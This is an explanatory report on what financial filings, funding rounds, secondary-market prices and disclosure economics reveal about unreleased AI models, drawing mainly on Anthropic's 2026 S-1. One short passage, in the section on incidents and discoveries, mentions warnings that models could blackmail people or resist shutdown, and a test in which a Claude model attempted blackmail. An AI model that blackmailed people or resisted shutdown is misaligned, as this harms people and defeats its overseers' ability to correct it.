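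The Exchange Act also excuses a company from certain record-keeping and accounting-control duties when it acts on a national-security agency's specific written directive.

### Anthropic's five months under review

The draft S-1 that Anthropic (2026) submitted to the SEC on June 1 stayed confidential for nearly five months. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company must publish its S-1 and every earlier draft at least 15 days before it starts its road show, the round of meetings with investors. Outsiders looking for hidden capability could then compare the June draft with the October version to see which statements about AI the company added, softened or removed.

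Much of Anthropic's financial information became public while its S-1 was still confidential. In June, Smalera assembled a substitute S-1 from funding announcements, investor materials that had reached the press, and SpaceX's filing. Martin Cid Magazine's *Anthropic files to go public* reported first-quarter revenue of $4.8 billion and a company forecast of $10.9 billion for the second quarter. The S-1 later reported second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, only 6% above the forecast.

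### Revenue and computing costs

虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) counts 338 pages in the filing, and ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) counts about 90 on risk. The filing's most solid new information was a consistent set of accounts. The table combines the October figures with those in the amendment that Anthropic filed on November 2. The first-quarter figures are the first-half figures minus the second-quarter figures.

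| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | About $7.3 billion | 160% | Not shown |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | About $3.4 billion | 71% | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | About $5.6 billion | 48% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | −$0.6 billion |

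(虎嗅网 gives 48% as the share for the whole first half. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts the cost for those six months at $8.9 billion, which is 55% of revenue, so the 48% must belong to the second quarter.)

The most useful figure for detecting a hidden model would be the share of computing spent on research. Anthropic's computing bill in 2023 was more than ten times its revenue, so it must include training as well as answering customers' questions. If research took between 25% and 80% of the third-quarter bill, the range assumed earlier for Alphabet, it accounted for $2.5 billion to $7.9 billion. That range is far too wide to show whether Anthropic was training something unusual.

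Anthropic's research costs other than computing were at most $5.6 billion in the third quarter. That is what remains of its operating costs of about $17.5 billion after subtracting computing and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. It covers researchers' pay as well as sales, administration and other costs. An extraordinary result from a small team would not be visible in a total that large.

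*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to the donation charge and to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments. This is a more ordinary explanation than a huge training run for the 77% jump in computing costs between the second and third quarters. Eleven days earlier, SpaceX had reported $5.03 billion of third-quarter revenue from "Customer B". The two figures may not cover exactly the same contracts, but their closeness suggests that a careful reader of SpaceX's report could already have identified a main cause of the loss.

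Customers who broke Anthropic's rules accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7–2.3 billion. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that some outside experts think much of this revenue came from distillation, in which a developer questions a rival's model on a huge scale to train its own. If they are right, competitors think Claude is well worth copying, but this is evidence only about models they can already use.

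### The missing third quarter

The October filing contained accounts only up to June 30, although the third quarter had ended 26 days earlier. Some people accused Anthropic of hiding a bad quarter. Mowshowitz disagreed, because he thought the company was not equipped to finish accounts of the required standard that quickly. He expected the third-quarter accounts in the next amendment, and they appeared a week later.

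The SEC's rules also prevented Anthropic from concealing its third-quarter results for long. The financial statements in a first registration statement can be no more than about 135 days old when it takes effect, so the June figures would have been too old after about November 12. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, so it had to include the third-quarter results.

Outsiders already knew much about Anthropic's third quarter. The October version gave customer numbers as of September 30 and some percentages for the first nine months. Bloomberg had reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, within 1% of the final figure, and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Outsiders did not have the ordinary operating result, which was a loss. Adjusted profit leaves out some costs, so Bloomberg's report was accurate but made the quarter look better than the accounts did.

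The gap was poor evidence of whether the company's results were good or bad, because a company with good results would have had the same accounting problem. The suspicion was still reasonable before the amendment, since a company with bad results might well prefer to publish late.

### Models that speed up research

The October filing lacked the most important passage about hidden capability, which Anthropic added to the risk factors in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Rijo quotes the company's view that, judging by internal estimates and expectations for future models, it "may imminently meet" its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs.

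凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) gives a longer translation of the passage. In it, Anthropic also admits that it had been slow to notice large increases in the speed of its research and might be slow again. It had concluded that no existing model crossed the line, though it was still assessing the data. It was also considering a policy change to keep humans in charge of developing frontier models.

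Anthropic had already described the general idea in June, in *When AI builds itself*. It reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025, and it used "closing the loop" to mean a future in which AI agents build and train models themselves. Mowshowitz thinks that closing the loop is the core business plan in the S-1, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. The amendment appears to have added the word "imminently" and the admission about past speed-ups.

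The disclosure is limited evidence. A company has little to lose by including a risk factor that never materialises, because nobody wins damages over a false alarm. The sceptics whom 凤凰网 mentions would add that a prospectus also promotes the company, and that a company about to build self-improving AI sounds like an exciting investment. Mowshowitz instead thinks Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company.

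The timing makes the passage more informative than most warnings. Anthropic's lawyers had a finished risk section on October 26 and changed it within a week. They may have been answering an SEC comment or have received new internal estimates. The Google+ case also gave them a reason to add the passage if the risk no longer seemed hypothetical. A company with nothing unusual in its laboratory could still have written such a passage, but it would have been less likely to add it so quickly.

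The statement that no existing model had crossed the line may be even more useful. On November 9, a week after the amendment, Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. It had almost certainly finished training them by November 2, so the statement presumably covered them while they were still secret. An outsider could therefore put an upper limit on one ability of a hidden model, and the company's liability under Section 11 backed that limit. The limit is soft because Anthropic wrote the definition and judged its own models against it.

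The S-1 was a worse guide to what Anthropic would do next. Mowshowitz inferred from it that the company would bring in outside evaluators on its own, but would slow its frontier work only if the whole industry did. Amodei announced the six-week training delay on November 30, twelve days after Anthropic priced the shares. The company's plans could have changed in that time. If it had already decided on the delay before the sale, a buyer might ask why the prospectus didn't mention it, although six weeks would probably be too short to count as material.

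### Incidents and discoveries

The warnings that drew the most press attention contained little news about capability. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights the warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which Anthropic's leaders had been giving in public for years. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes The Register on the warnings that models could blackmail people or resist being shut down. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 had already described a model attempting blackmail in a test.

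Incidents in which Claude models entered real computer systems are better evidence of capability than a general warning, because they show what a model managed to do outside a test. But the incidents that investors read about in October were apparently not new either. They are probably the three real-world incidents that Anthropic had described in a post by the start of August, so a reader of the company's blog would have known about them almost three months earlier.

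*Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it has begun to make biological discoveries with Claude, including "a molecular machine" that might become a gene-editing tool. The quoted passage doesn't name the molecule or the model used to find it, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the discovery needed an unreleased model or just a lot of work with a public one.

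### SpaceX and Alphabet

SpaceX's S-1 of May 2026 revealed more about Anthropic than about SpaceX's own AI, because it included Anthropic contract terms that had not been public. The filing also disclosed that SpaceX was training Grok 5, but this was already known. Elon Musk had been promising the model since 2025 and had publicly discussed its size and when it would be ready.

Alphabet's annual report for 2024 shows how little a large listed developer has to reveal. Alphabet reported $49.3 billion of research and development spending that year, which covered search, advertising technology, phones and self-driving cars as well as AI. It grouped the cost of developing its general AI models with various corporate costs under "Alphabet-level activities" and gave no separate figure for the models.

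Alphabet's report came out in early February 2025 and discussed Gemini models that Google had already announced. It did not mention Gemini 2.5 Pro, a clear improvement on those models, which Google released about seven weeks later and must have been well into developing by then. Nothing suggests that Alphabet broke any rule. One better model was probably not material to a company with $350 billion of revenue, though it might have been to a company the size of Anthropic.

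## What private funding rounds and secondary share sales reveal

Private investors can learn about a hidden model directly, because they can ask to see it before they agree on a price. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, watched a demonstration of GPT-4 in September 2022, six months before the public knew about it. Microsoft then announced a new investment in OpenAI, and by February 2023 it had built the model into its Bing search engine. The investment reportedly valued OpenAI at about $29 billion, roughly a thousand times its reported 2022 revenue of about $28 million.

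An outsider who took that price as a sign of a hidden model would have been right, but ChatGPT's popularity explains the price about as well. ChatGPT had come out on November 30 and had tens of millions of users by January. The timing of the talks was a better clue, since reporters had heard about them in October, before ChatGPT was released.

### How investors arrive at a price

In a typical funding round, one or a few lead investors negotiate the price and the others accept it. The leads sign a confidentiality agreement and get access to a data room, which is an online folder of accounts, forecasts, major contracts and a list of shareholders. The company decides whether to also show them an unreleased model. Smaller investors mostly rely on the leads.

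Some investors know things about a developer that it did not disclose to investors during the funding round. Investors in Anthropic's $65 billion Series H round in May 2026 included Amazon, which Anthropic described as its main cloud provider and training partner, and the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix. These companies can learn about a developer's plans from its orders. But when many investors compete for a round, the most optimistic bidder may set the price instead of the best-informed one.

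The valuation that reaches the press is nearly always the post-money valuation:

**Post-money valuation** = price per share in the new round × all shares, including stock options and shares of other classes

For Series H, the formula gives $589.01 × about 1.64 billion shares, or $965 billion. But Forge's *Anthropic stock* lists 163 million Series H shares at $20.93 or $50.48 each. Those prices also appear in earlier rounds, so investors were probably converting older loans into shares. These shares made up 62% of the new shares and brought in about 8% of the money, but the formula values each one at $589.01.

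Some of the money also reflected earlier decisions. Amazon and other cloud companies had already committed $15 billion of the $65 billion.

### Why the headline valuation is usually too high

The formula treats all shares as equally valuable, but new investors usually get preferred shares, which have protections that employees' common shares lack. The most common protection is a liquidation preference. If someone buys the company, preferred shareholders can either take their money back before anyone else gets paid or convert to common shares if that is worth more.

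Suppose an investor pays $100 million for 10 million preferred shares in a company with 90 million common shares. The price is $10 a share, so the post-money valuation is $1 billion. The company is equally likely to succeed or fail, and someone then buys it.

| Outcome | Sale price | Investor receives | Common shareholders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | $1,400 million | $140 million (10%, by converting) | $1,260 million |
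| Failure | $60 million | $60 million (by using the preference) | Nothing |
| Average | $730 million | $100 million | $630 million |

The investor paid a fair price, because the average payout is $100 million. But the whole company is worth only $730 million, so the post-money valuation is 37% too high, and a common share is worth $7 rather than $10.

Better terms for the investor can also raise the valuation without any improvement in the company's prospects. If the founders promise 1.5 times the investor's money back, a fair price for the same 10 million shares is $120 million. The investor then gets $180 million after a success and $60 million after a failure, an average of $120 million. The post-money valuation rises to $1.2 billion.

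In August 2008, after several failed launches, SpaceX promised new investors twice their money back and reported a valuation 36% higher than in the previous round. *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) estimates that the company's fair value had fallen by 67%.

Gornall and Strebulaev read the legal terms of 135 American unicorns (private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion) and estimated what each class of share was worth. On average, the post-money valuation was 48% above fair value, and 14 companies were valued at more than double their fair value. Common shares were overvalued by 56%. By these estimates, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

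Gornall and Strebulaev's most striking example is the payments company Square. In October 2014 it sold preferred shares at $15.46, for a post-money valuation of $6 billion, and guaranteed the buyers at least $18.56 a share if it went public. Gornall and Strebulaev put the company's fair value at $2.2 billion. Square went public in November 2015 at $9 a share and had to give those investors extra shares to make up the difference.

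These estimates correct for the terms of the deal, but they assume that the new investors paid the right price for their shares, so they can't show whether investors were too optimistic about the company.

The correction is probably much smaller for Anthropic. Forge lists a plain preference of one times the money invested for every round, with no class of preferred shares ranking above another. Anthropic's valuation may still have been somewhat inflated, but these terms didn't change, so they can't explain why it rose so quickly.

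### Anthropic's valuation and its revenue

If investors had privately seen something extraordinary, they should have been willing to pay more per dollar of visible revenue. The table compares Anthropic's valuations with its run-rate revenue, using figures from its announcements (Anthropic, 2025; Anthropic, 2026), Forge's list of rounds, and the accounts in its S-1.

| Date | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
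|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | About $1 billion in January | At most about 62 |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | Over $5 billion in August | At most 37 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | Over $47 billion | At most 20.5 |
| November 2026 (public offering) | About $1.5 trillion | $68 billion (third quarter × 4) | About 22 |

Anthropic's valuation-to-revenue multiple fell in every private round. Between February and May, its valuation grew 2.5-fold while its revenue grew 3.4-fold. At February's multiple, the company would have been worth nearly $1.3 trillion in May. The small rise in the multiple in November probably means little, because the revenue figure covers July to September. If revenue had grown another 10% by the time of the offering, the multiple would have been about 20.

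Visible revenue is therefore enough to explain the increase in Anthropic's valuation. But the test is less decisive than it looks, because investors agree on a price some time before the company announces it, and Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast. Its run-rate revenue was $10 billion at the end of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). If investors agreed on the February price then, six weeks before the announcement, they paid 38 times revenue. If revenue grew smoothly from February to May, it was about $25.5 billion six weeks before it reached $47 billion, and the May valuation was also 38 times that. The multiple may therefore have been flat, and it would have risen if the delay was longer than six weeks. Revenue would still explain most of the increase in valuation.

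A growing company's multiple also tends to fall, because it has less growth ahead of it. Good private news could slow that fall without reversing it. For example, if a secret demonstration persuaded investors to pay 10% more in May, it would have raised the multiple from 18.7 to the figure in the table and added $88 billion to Anthropic's value. The table would still show a steady decline.

Such news would affect the price mainly through expected growth. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic would need $345–450 billion in revenue in 2030 to justify a valuation of $965 billion. Revenue would have to grow from $47 billion by about 65–75% a year for four years. Investors might expect that growth because they had seen a remarkable model, or because Anthropic had just grown much faster than that.

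The dates also make these rounds a poor test for Claude Mythos, the hacking model that leaked in March, because Anthropic announced no round during the month when the model was in use but still secret. It announced the February round twelve days before its staff began using an early version, and the May round seven weeks after it officially announced Mythos Preview. Investors in February might still have heard about promising training results.

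Anthropic's funding price then appeared in other companies' accounts, where it could look like separate evidence. AllMind quotes Amazon's report for the second quarter of 2026, in which Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic preferred stock by about $50.5 billion. Amazon attributed the increase to prices in Anthropic's funding rounds, so it was not an independent judgement by a company that knows Anthropic well. Anthropic's own accounts showed a net loss of $80.75 billion for the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from revaluing notes convertible into shares, which had risen in value with the share price. A reader who saw only the loss could have mistaken the effect of a rising share price for very poor business results.

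### Billions for companies without a product

The revenue test can't be used on a company with no revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two others in June 2024. The company said its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before then. That September, when it had about ten employees, it raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion. In April 2025 it raised $2 billion at a reported valuation of $32 billion.

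The $5 billion valuation almost certainly reflected the founders' reputation, since the company's ten people had been working for only three months. Sutskever had helped create both AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, and the GPT models. The later increase is harder to explain. Sutskever may have shown investors impressive results, but AI companies' valuations were rising generally, and investors may have been willing to bet on a small chance of a very large return.

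Investors would not need much optimism to justify a $32 billion valuation. If success would make the company worth $2 trillion and failure would make it worthless, that price is fair at a 1.6% chance of success. An investor who wants a return of 30% a year and expects to wait five years would need a chance of about 6%. Some investors could believe, without seeing any results, that a famous researcher with $3 billion to spend has that chance.

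Investors in such a company may not lose everything if it fails, because larger companies want its staff. Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025, and when Sutskever refused, it hired co-founder Daniel Gross. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 at a valuation of about $4 billion. Microsoft hired most of its staff nine months later, after which Inflection's investors reportedly got their money back with a small profit. This protection raises the price a rational investor will pay for a stake in a company that is unlikely to succeed.

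Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, is a useful comparison because it soon revealed what it had been making. It raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, before releasing anything. Its first product, Tinker, came out in October and helps researchers fine-tune other companies' open-weight models. Tinker was not the secret frontier model that someone might have inferred from the valuation.

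A high valuation for a company without a product is weak evidence of hidden capability. A second round at a much higher valuation is somewhat better evidence, especially if existing investors who have followed the research put in a lot more money and valuations in the rest of the industry haven't changed.

### Investor decks that leaked

The slides a company shows investors can give more specific information than the price those investors pay for shares. In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained a deck in which Anthropic described a planned model, "Claude-Next", that would be ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day. Anthropic expected to spend $1 billion over the next 18 months and to need about 10^25 operations to train the model. It wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years.

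The forecast of computing power was good. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, and Epoch AI later estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that training it took about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. Anthropic also had no trouble raising the money. By the end of 2024, Amazon and Google alone had committed $10 billion.

Nobody can really check the promise of a model ten times more capable, because capability has no agreed unit. Anthropic's boldest prediction was that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". So far this looks wrong, because several companies have competed for the lead and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was close to the best models in July 2026.

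An outsider who read the deck in 2023 would have learned something valuable, roughly how large a model Anthropic hoped to train a year later, but this was only a plan. GPT-4 had probably already used about twice the planned 10^25 operations. OpenAI had kept that figure secret, so readers of the deck could easily mistake a plan to catch up for a plan to leap ahead. TechCrunch, writing three weeks after GPT-4's release, said that 10^25 operations was several orders of magnitude more than the largest models of the time had used.

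Investors who had presumably seen the deck don't seem to have paid extra for Claude-Next. Anthropic closed its next round in May 2023 at $11.23 a share, the same price as the previous round, according to Forge. The valuation rose from $4.02 billion to $4.55 billion only because there were more shares. By October the price had reached $30, after Anthropic released Claude 2 and announced a large investment from Amazon.

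Other leaked investor documents have mostly been about money. In September 2024 the New York Times reported that OpenAI expected $11.6 billion of revenue in 2025. OpenAI made about $13 billion that year. The company also expected to raise the $20 price of a ChatGPT subscription by $2 before the end of 2024, but didn't. Anthropic's forecast for the second quarter of 2026 was also close to the result. Leaked forecasts have been a fairly good guide to sales, but they rarely contain test results for an unreleased model.

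### Ways to buy private shares

Between funding rounds, people who already own shares may sell them to others. These secondary sales bring the company no money, and they can take place on many more days than funding rounds do. Buyers have several routes:

- **Brokers** such as Forge match a shareholder who wants to sell with a buyer. The company usually has to approve the transfer.
- **Special-purpose vehicles** are companies set up to hold the shares. Investors buy a piece of the vehicle and pay its manager fees.
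- **Tender offers** let employees sell some of their shares at a fixed price, usually to investors chosen by the company.
- **Tokens and other crypto contracts** track a company's estimated value, often without giving the buyer any shares. When Robinhood offered "OpenAI tokens" to European customers in 2025, OpenAI said that they were not OpenAI equity.
- **Listed funds** own private shares, and anyone can buy the fund's own shares on an exchange.

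The most recent prices for OpenAI and Anthropic come from a mix of these sources. Anthropic now has a public share price, so analysts can compare its earlier secondary prices with what public investors later paid.

| Date in 2026 | Type of price | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | OpenAI's funding round | – | $852 billion |
| May | Anthropic's funding round | $965 billion | – |
| July | Secondary market | $1.2 trillion | $908 billion |
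| August | OpenAI's tender offer | – | $852 billion |
| November 10 | Crypto contract | About $1.7 trillion | – |
| November 18 | Anthropic's public offering | About $1.5 trillion | – |
| November 20 | Nasdaq | $1.6 trillion | – |
| Early December | Target for a private sale | – | $1.25 trillion |

The July figures are from *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026), and the value after Anthropic's first trading week is from *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). The December figure, from *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026), is OpenAI's lowered target, and no one has yet paid that price.

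### How well secondary prices predict

The crypto contract came close to Anthropic's first-day trading price. On November 10 it implied $98 per share, when the company was planning to charge $70–78, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Pre-IPO Contract Implies $98 Share Price Above Offer Range* (2026). Anthropic eventually charged $83, but the shares were trading at about $96 later on their first day (Wheatley (2026), in *After Anthropic prices IPO higher than expected, shares shoot up 34%*). The contract was also easy to trade, with about $250 million changing hands in 24 hours across it and a similar one.

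But predicting a share price only requires a good sense of what other investors will pay. In late October, Bloomberg reported Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which had grown more slowly than before. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's value on prediction markets fell by only about 4%, and thinks the drop was small because people already knew its models had recently been less useful in practice than rivals'. That is a sensible reaction to public information about released models.

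The July prices offer a rough test of whether secondary buyers knew about unreleased models. Anthropic's secondary price was 24% above its last funding round, while OpenAI's was only 7% above its own. Buyers with that knowledge might have favoured OpenAI, which was probably well into developing GPT-6 Astra. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic then struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, partly because Astra was impressive. The July prices showed no visible sign of Astra, though this is a single comparison and a company's value depends on much more than its next model.

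The July price probably contained little information, because almost nobody was willing to sell. With so few sellers, one eager buyer can set the price, and people who think the company is overvalued have no easy way to bet against it. Forge warns that its price estimates may rest on "a very limited number of inputs".

Transfer restrictions make secondary share prices even harder to interpret. *Anthropic IPO & Cap Table* (Negi, 2026) reports that Anthropic treated unauthorised vehicles and tokens as void. A buyer might therefore demand a discount for the risk of ending up with nothing, which would make the company look less valuable, while a careless buyer would ignore the risk and pay full price. An outsider who sees only the price can't tell whether it includes that discount.

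Fees raise the apparent valuation. Suppose a vehicle buys shares at a price that values Anthropic at $1.2 trillion and adds a 10% fee. If a second vehicle buys a piece of the first and adds another 10%, the final buyer pays as if the company were worth about $1.45 trillion. Shortly before the public offering, some investors were charging for early access to shares they only expected to receive (Lasmarias, 2026, *Anthropic Isn’t Public Yet, but Access Already Comes With a Markup*).

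Listed funds show how much scarcity alone can add to a share price. Destiny Tech100, a fund with stakes in SpaceX and OpenAI, began trading in New York in March 2024. Within two weeks its shares cost roughly twenty times the value of its holdings per share. Nothing comparable had happened to the companies it owned, but ordinary investors had few other ways to buy shares in them.

### Employees who sell and employees who hold

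A tender offer is more interesting than a broker's quote because the possible sellers include people who use the hidden models. If they turn down a good price, perhaps they know the company will soon be worth more.

OpenAI has run three large tender offers, worth more than $15 billion in total, according to 李's *IPO前再套现*. In the one that closed in October 2025, staff could sell up to $10.3 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation, but they sold only $6.6 billion. Some people close to the deal took the shortfall as a sign of confidence. Employees who kept their shares did well, since OpenAI's valuation reached $852 billion five months later. But Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between September and February, so OpenAI's staff could have done well by betting on AI in general, without knowing anything special about OpenAI.

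Employee share sales are even less informative. An engineer with nearly all their wealth in one company has good reason to sell some shares, however impressive its next model is, and may also want to buy a house or pay a tax bill. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) quotes a description of tender offers as "just a release valve for liquidity". OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, less than 1% of the two companies' combined value.

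The fixed price in a tender offer also affects how many people sell. OpenAI's sale of about $7 billion in August 2026 used the March valuation of $852 billion, although the secondary market had valued the company at $908 billion in July. An employee could have declined to sell simply because the offer looked about 6% too low. Comparing researchers with sales staff in the same tender offer would be more informative, because both groups face the same price but researchers usually see new models first. If researchers kept far more of their shares than usual, that would be evidence of hidden capability, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish such figures.

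OpenAI was keeping an important breakthrough secret during an earlier tender offer. In October 2023, investors were negotiating to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. By about November, OpenAI had the breakthrough behind its reasoning model o1, about ten months before the public could try the model. The sale went through in early 2024 at about the price already under discussion. Some of the employees who sold must have known about the breakthrough, but the buyers had settled on a price without taking it into account. By October 2024, three weeks after the release of an o1 preview, new investors were valuing OpenAI at $157 billion.

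## How hype and selective disclosure distort the evidence

The investors who bought shares from OpenAI's staff missed a real breakthrough because OpenAI had kept quiet about it. Outsiders can also pay for a breakthrough that exists only in a company's publicity. Much of the financial record comes from people who profit when outsiders read it a particular way, so it helps to ask what those people would have published if the truth were different.

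A company can mislead outsiders with a false claim, such as saying that software does work that call-centre staff actually do. It can also use puffery, which is praise too vague to be true or false, such as calling a new model a "step change". American courts usually dismiss lawsuits over puffery because no reasonable investor would rely on it. Some companies publish true facts chosen because they are flattering. For example, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%, but its ordinary accounts showed a loss. A company can also say nothing, which US law often allows.

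Outsiders can sometimes catch a false claim by testing it, and they can ignore puffery. Selective disclosure and silence are harder to deal with because everything the company has published is true.

### What a boast is worth

By Bayes' rule, a company's boast is evidence that it has a hidden model only if companies with hidden models boast more often than companies without them. The table starts from a 20% chance that the model exists and uses invented rates of boasting.

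| Companies with a hidden model that boast | Companies without one that boast | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the model after a boast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 20% |
| 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 25% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.67 | 14% |

In the first row, even a confident boast is not evidence either way about whether the company has the model. In the last row, the boast is evidence that the company doesn't have it, which could happen if companies with a real secret kept quiet to protect it while companies without one boasted because they needed attention.

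Cheap talk is a statement that costs nothing to make and that nobody can check. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that how much a listener can learn from it depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's. In an AI version of their standard example, a company knows its model's true ability on a scale from 0 to 100, while investors initially consider every score equally likely. The company wants investors to believe the score is 10 points higher than it is. It can't credibly report exact scores, because investors would expect exaggeration and discount them. At most, it can credibly tell investors whether the model is "weak", meaning a score below 30, or "strong", meaning a score above 30. If the company wants to exaggerate by 25 points or more, investors can learn nothing from what it tells them.

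A company selling shares presumably wants to exaggerate a lot. Its statements are more informative when they also reach someone it would rather not impress, such as a regulator.

Michael Spence had already described a solution in 1973. A signal can be convincing if it is much harder to send for people who lack a quality than for people who have it. His example was education. If able workers find a degree easier to earn, employers can treat it as a sign of ability even if the workers learned nothing useful.

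High spending alone doesn't show that a company has an extraordinary model. Renting computers for $15 billion a year costs the same with or without one, although a company that has one can more easily earn the money back. OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is much clearer evidence, because a company without a very capable system would have had to find people who could settle the problem themselves.

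### When silence is bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that investors should sometimes read silence as the worst possible news. In a simple example, three companies each have a secret model. One model is worth nothing, one $20 billion and one $100 billion. Investors know these values but not which company has which model. Each company wants the highest valuation it can get today and can prove what its model is worth by letting outsiders test it.

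Suppose three AI companies have models worth nothing, $20 billion and $100 billion, and investors know these values but not which company has which model. Each company can invite testers to reveal its model's value. If none does, investors value each model at the average, $40 billion. The company with the $100 billion model therefore invites the testers in. Investors then know that the other two models are worth nothing and $20 billion, so they value each at $10 billion. Now the company with the $20 billion model also gains by inviting testers. Once it does, investors know that the remaining model is worthless. Economists call this process unravelling.

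Robert Verrecchia pointed out in 1983 that disclosure can be costly, for instance because it helps rivals. Suppose showing the model costs its owner $30 billion. The best company still gains by disclosing, ending up with $70 billion instead of $40 billion. The middle company would lose $10 billion by disclosing, so it stays quiet and the unravelling stops.

Ronald Dye found another exception in 1985, for cases where investors can't tell whether a company has anything to disclose. Suppose two companies have models worth $100 billion, two have models worth $20 billion, and two have worthless models. One company in each pair has no test results yet, and disclosure is free. The company that knows its model is worth $100 billion discloses it. The other five stay silent, and their models are worth $140 billion in total, or $28 billion each on average. A company that knows its model is worth $20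 billion is better off staying silent, because investors will value it at that average.

| Situation | Which models companies disclose | Value investors put on a silent company's model |
|---|---|---|
| Free disclosure, all companies have results | $100 billion and $20 billion | Nothing |
| Disclosure costs $30 billion | $100 billion only | $10 billion |
| Disclosure costs $95 billion | None | $40 billion |
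| Free disclosure, half of the companies have no results yet | $100 billion only, if tested | $28 billion |

Both exceptions seem to fit frontier AI. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning from users, yet DeepSeek released a model of roughly equal ability about four months later. It is hard to prove that the preview helped DeepSeek, but DeepSeek at least learned from it that the approach worked. Outsiders also rarely know whether a developer has finished training its next model, so they can't tell whether a silent developer is hiding a disappointing result or has nothing to report.

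Unravelling also requires a company to care about its current valuation. A developer that has just raised money can wait to disclose, so its silence carries very little information.

### AI that was really people

The SEC has brought several cases over "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate or invent their use of AI. Delphia, an investment adviser in Toronto, claimed from 2019 to 2023 that it fed clients' data into AI that predicted which companies were "about to make it big". According to the SEC (2024), it had no such capability. Another adviser, Global Predictions, falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The two firms paid a combined $400,000 in penalties without admitting or denying the findings.

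Presto Automation's deception was subtler. Presto sold a system that took drive-through orders, and it reported that more than 95% of orders needed no human intervention. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) explains that Presto counted only intervention by restaurant staff. Workers in the Philippines, India and elsewhere typed in every order taken with the first version of Presto's own technology, and about 70% of orders taken with a later version. One executive objected internally that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto explained its use of human workers in detail only after it learned that the SEC was investigating.

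Nate, a private company, offered an app that was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any shopping site. Prosecutors allege that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre did the shopping (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that displayed the rate and called the data a trade secret. Investors asked about automation before they bought and still invested over $42 million, according to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025).

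Some AI start-ups face accusations about their finances instead. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) describes a company that raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 small investors, allegedly by misstating its projected revenue, valuation and customer demand. The company settled in August 2026.

These companies were tiny compared with OpenAI or Google, and millions of people test a frontier developer's public models every day, so the cases are weak evidence that frontier developers invent capabilities. They are better evidence that investors' checks can fail when investors can't test the product directly, as is normally the case with an unreleased model. An honest developer would also refuse to share details by citing trade secrets, so outsiders can learn almost nothing from that excuse.

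SEC enforcement chief David Woodcock told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency is now looking more broadly at AI companies' disclosures to investors. Reuters did not name any company under review, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026).

### OpenAI's missing $20 billion

A wrong number can also spread without anybody clearly lying. On September 29, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown by more than 70% since the start of the third quarter, to almost $70 billion. Nine days later, the *Financial Times* put the September figure at nearly $50 billion.

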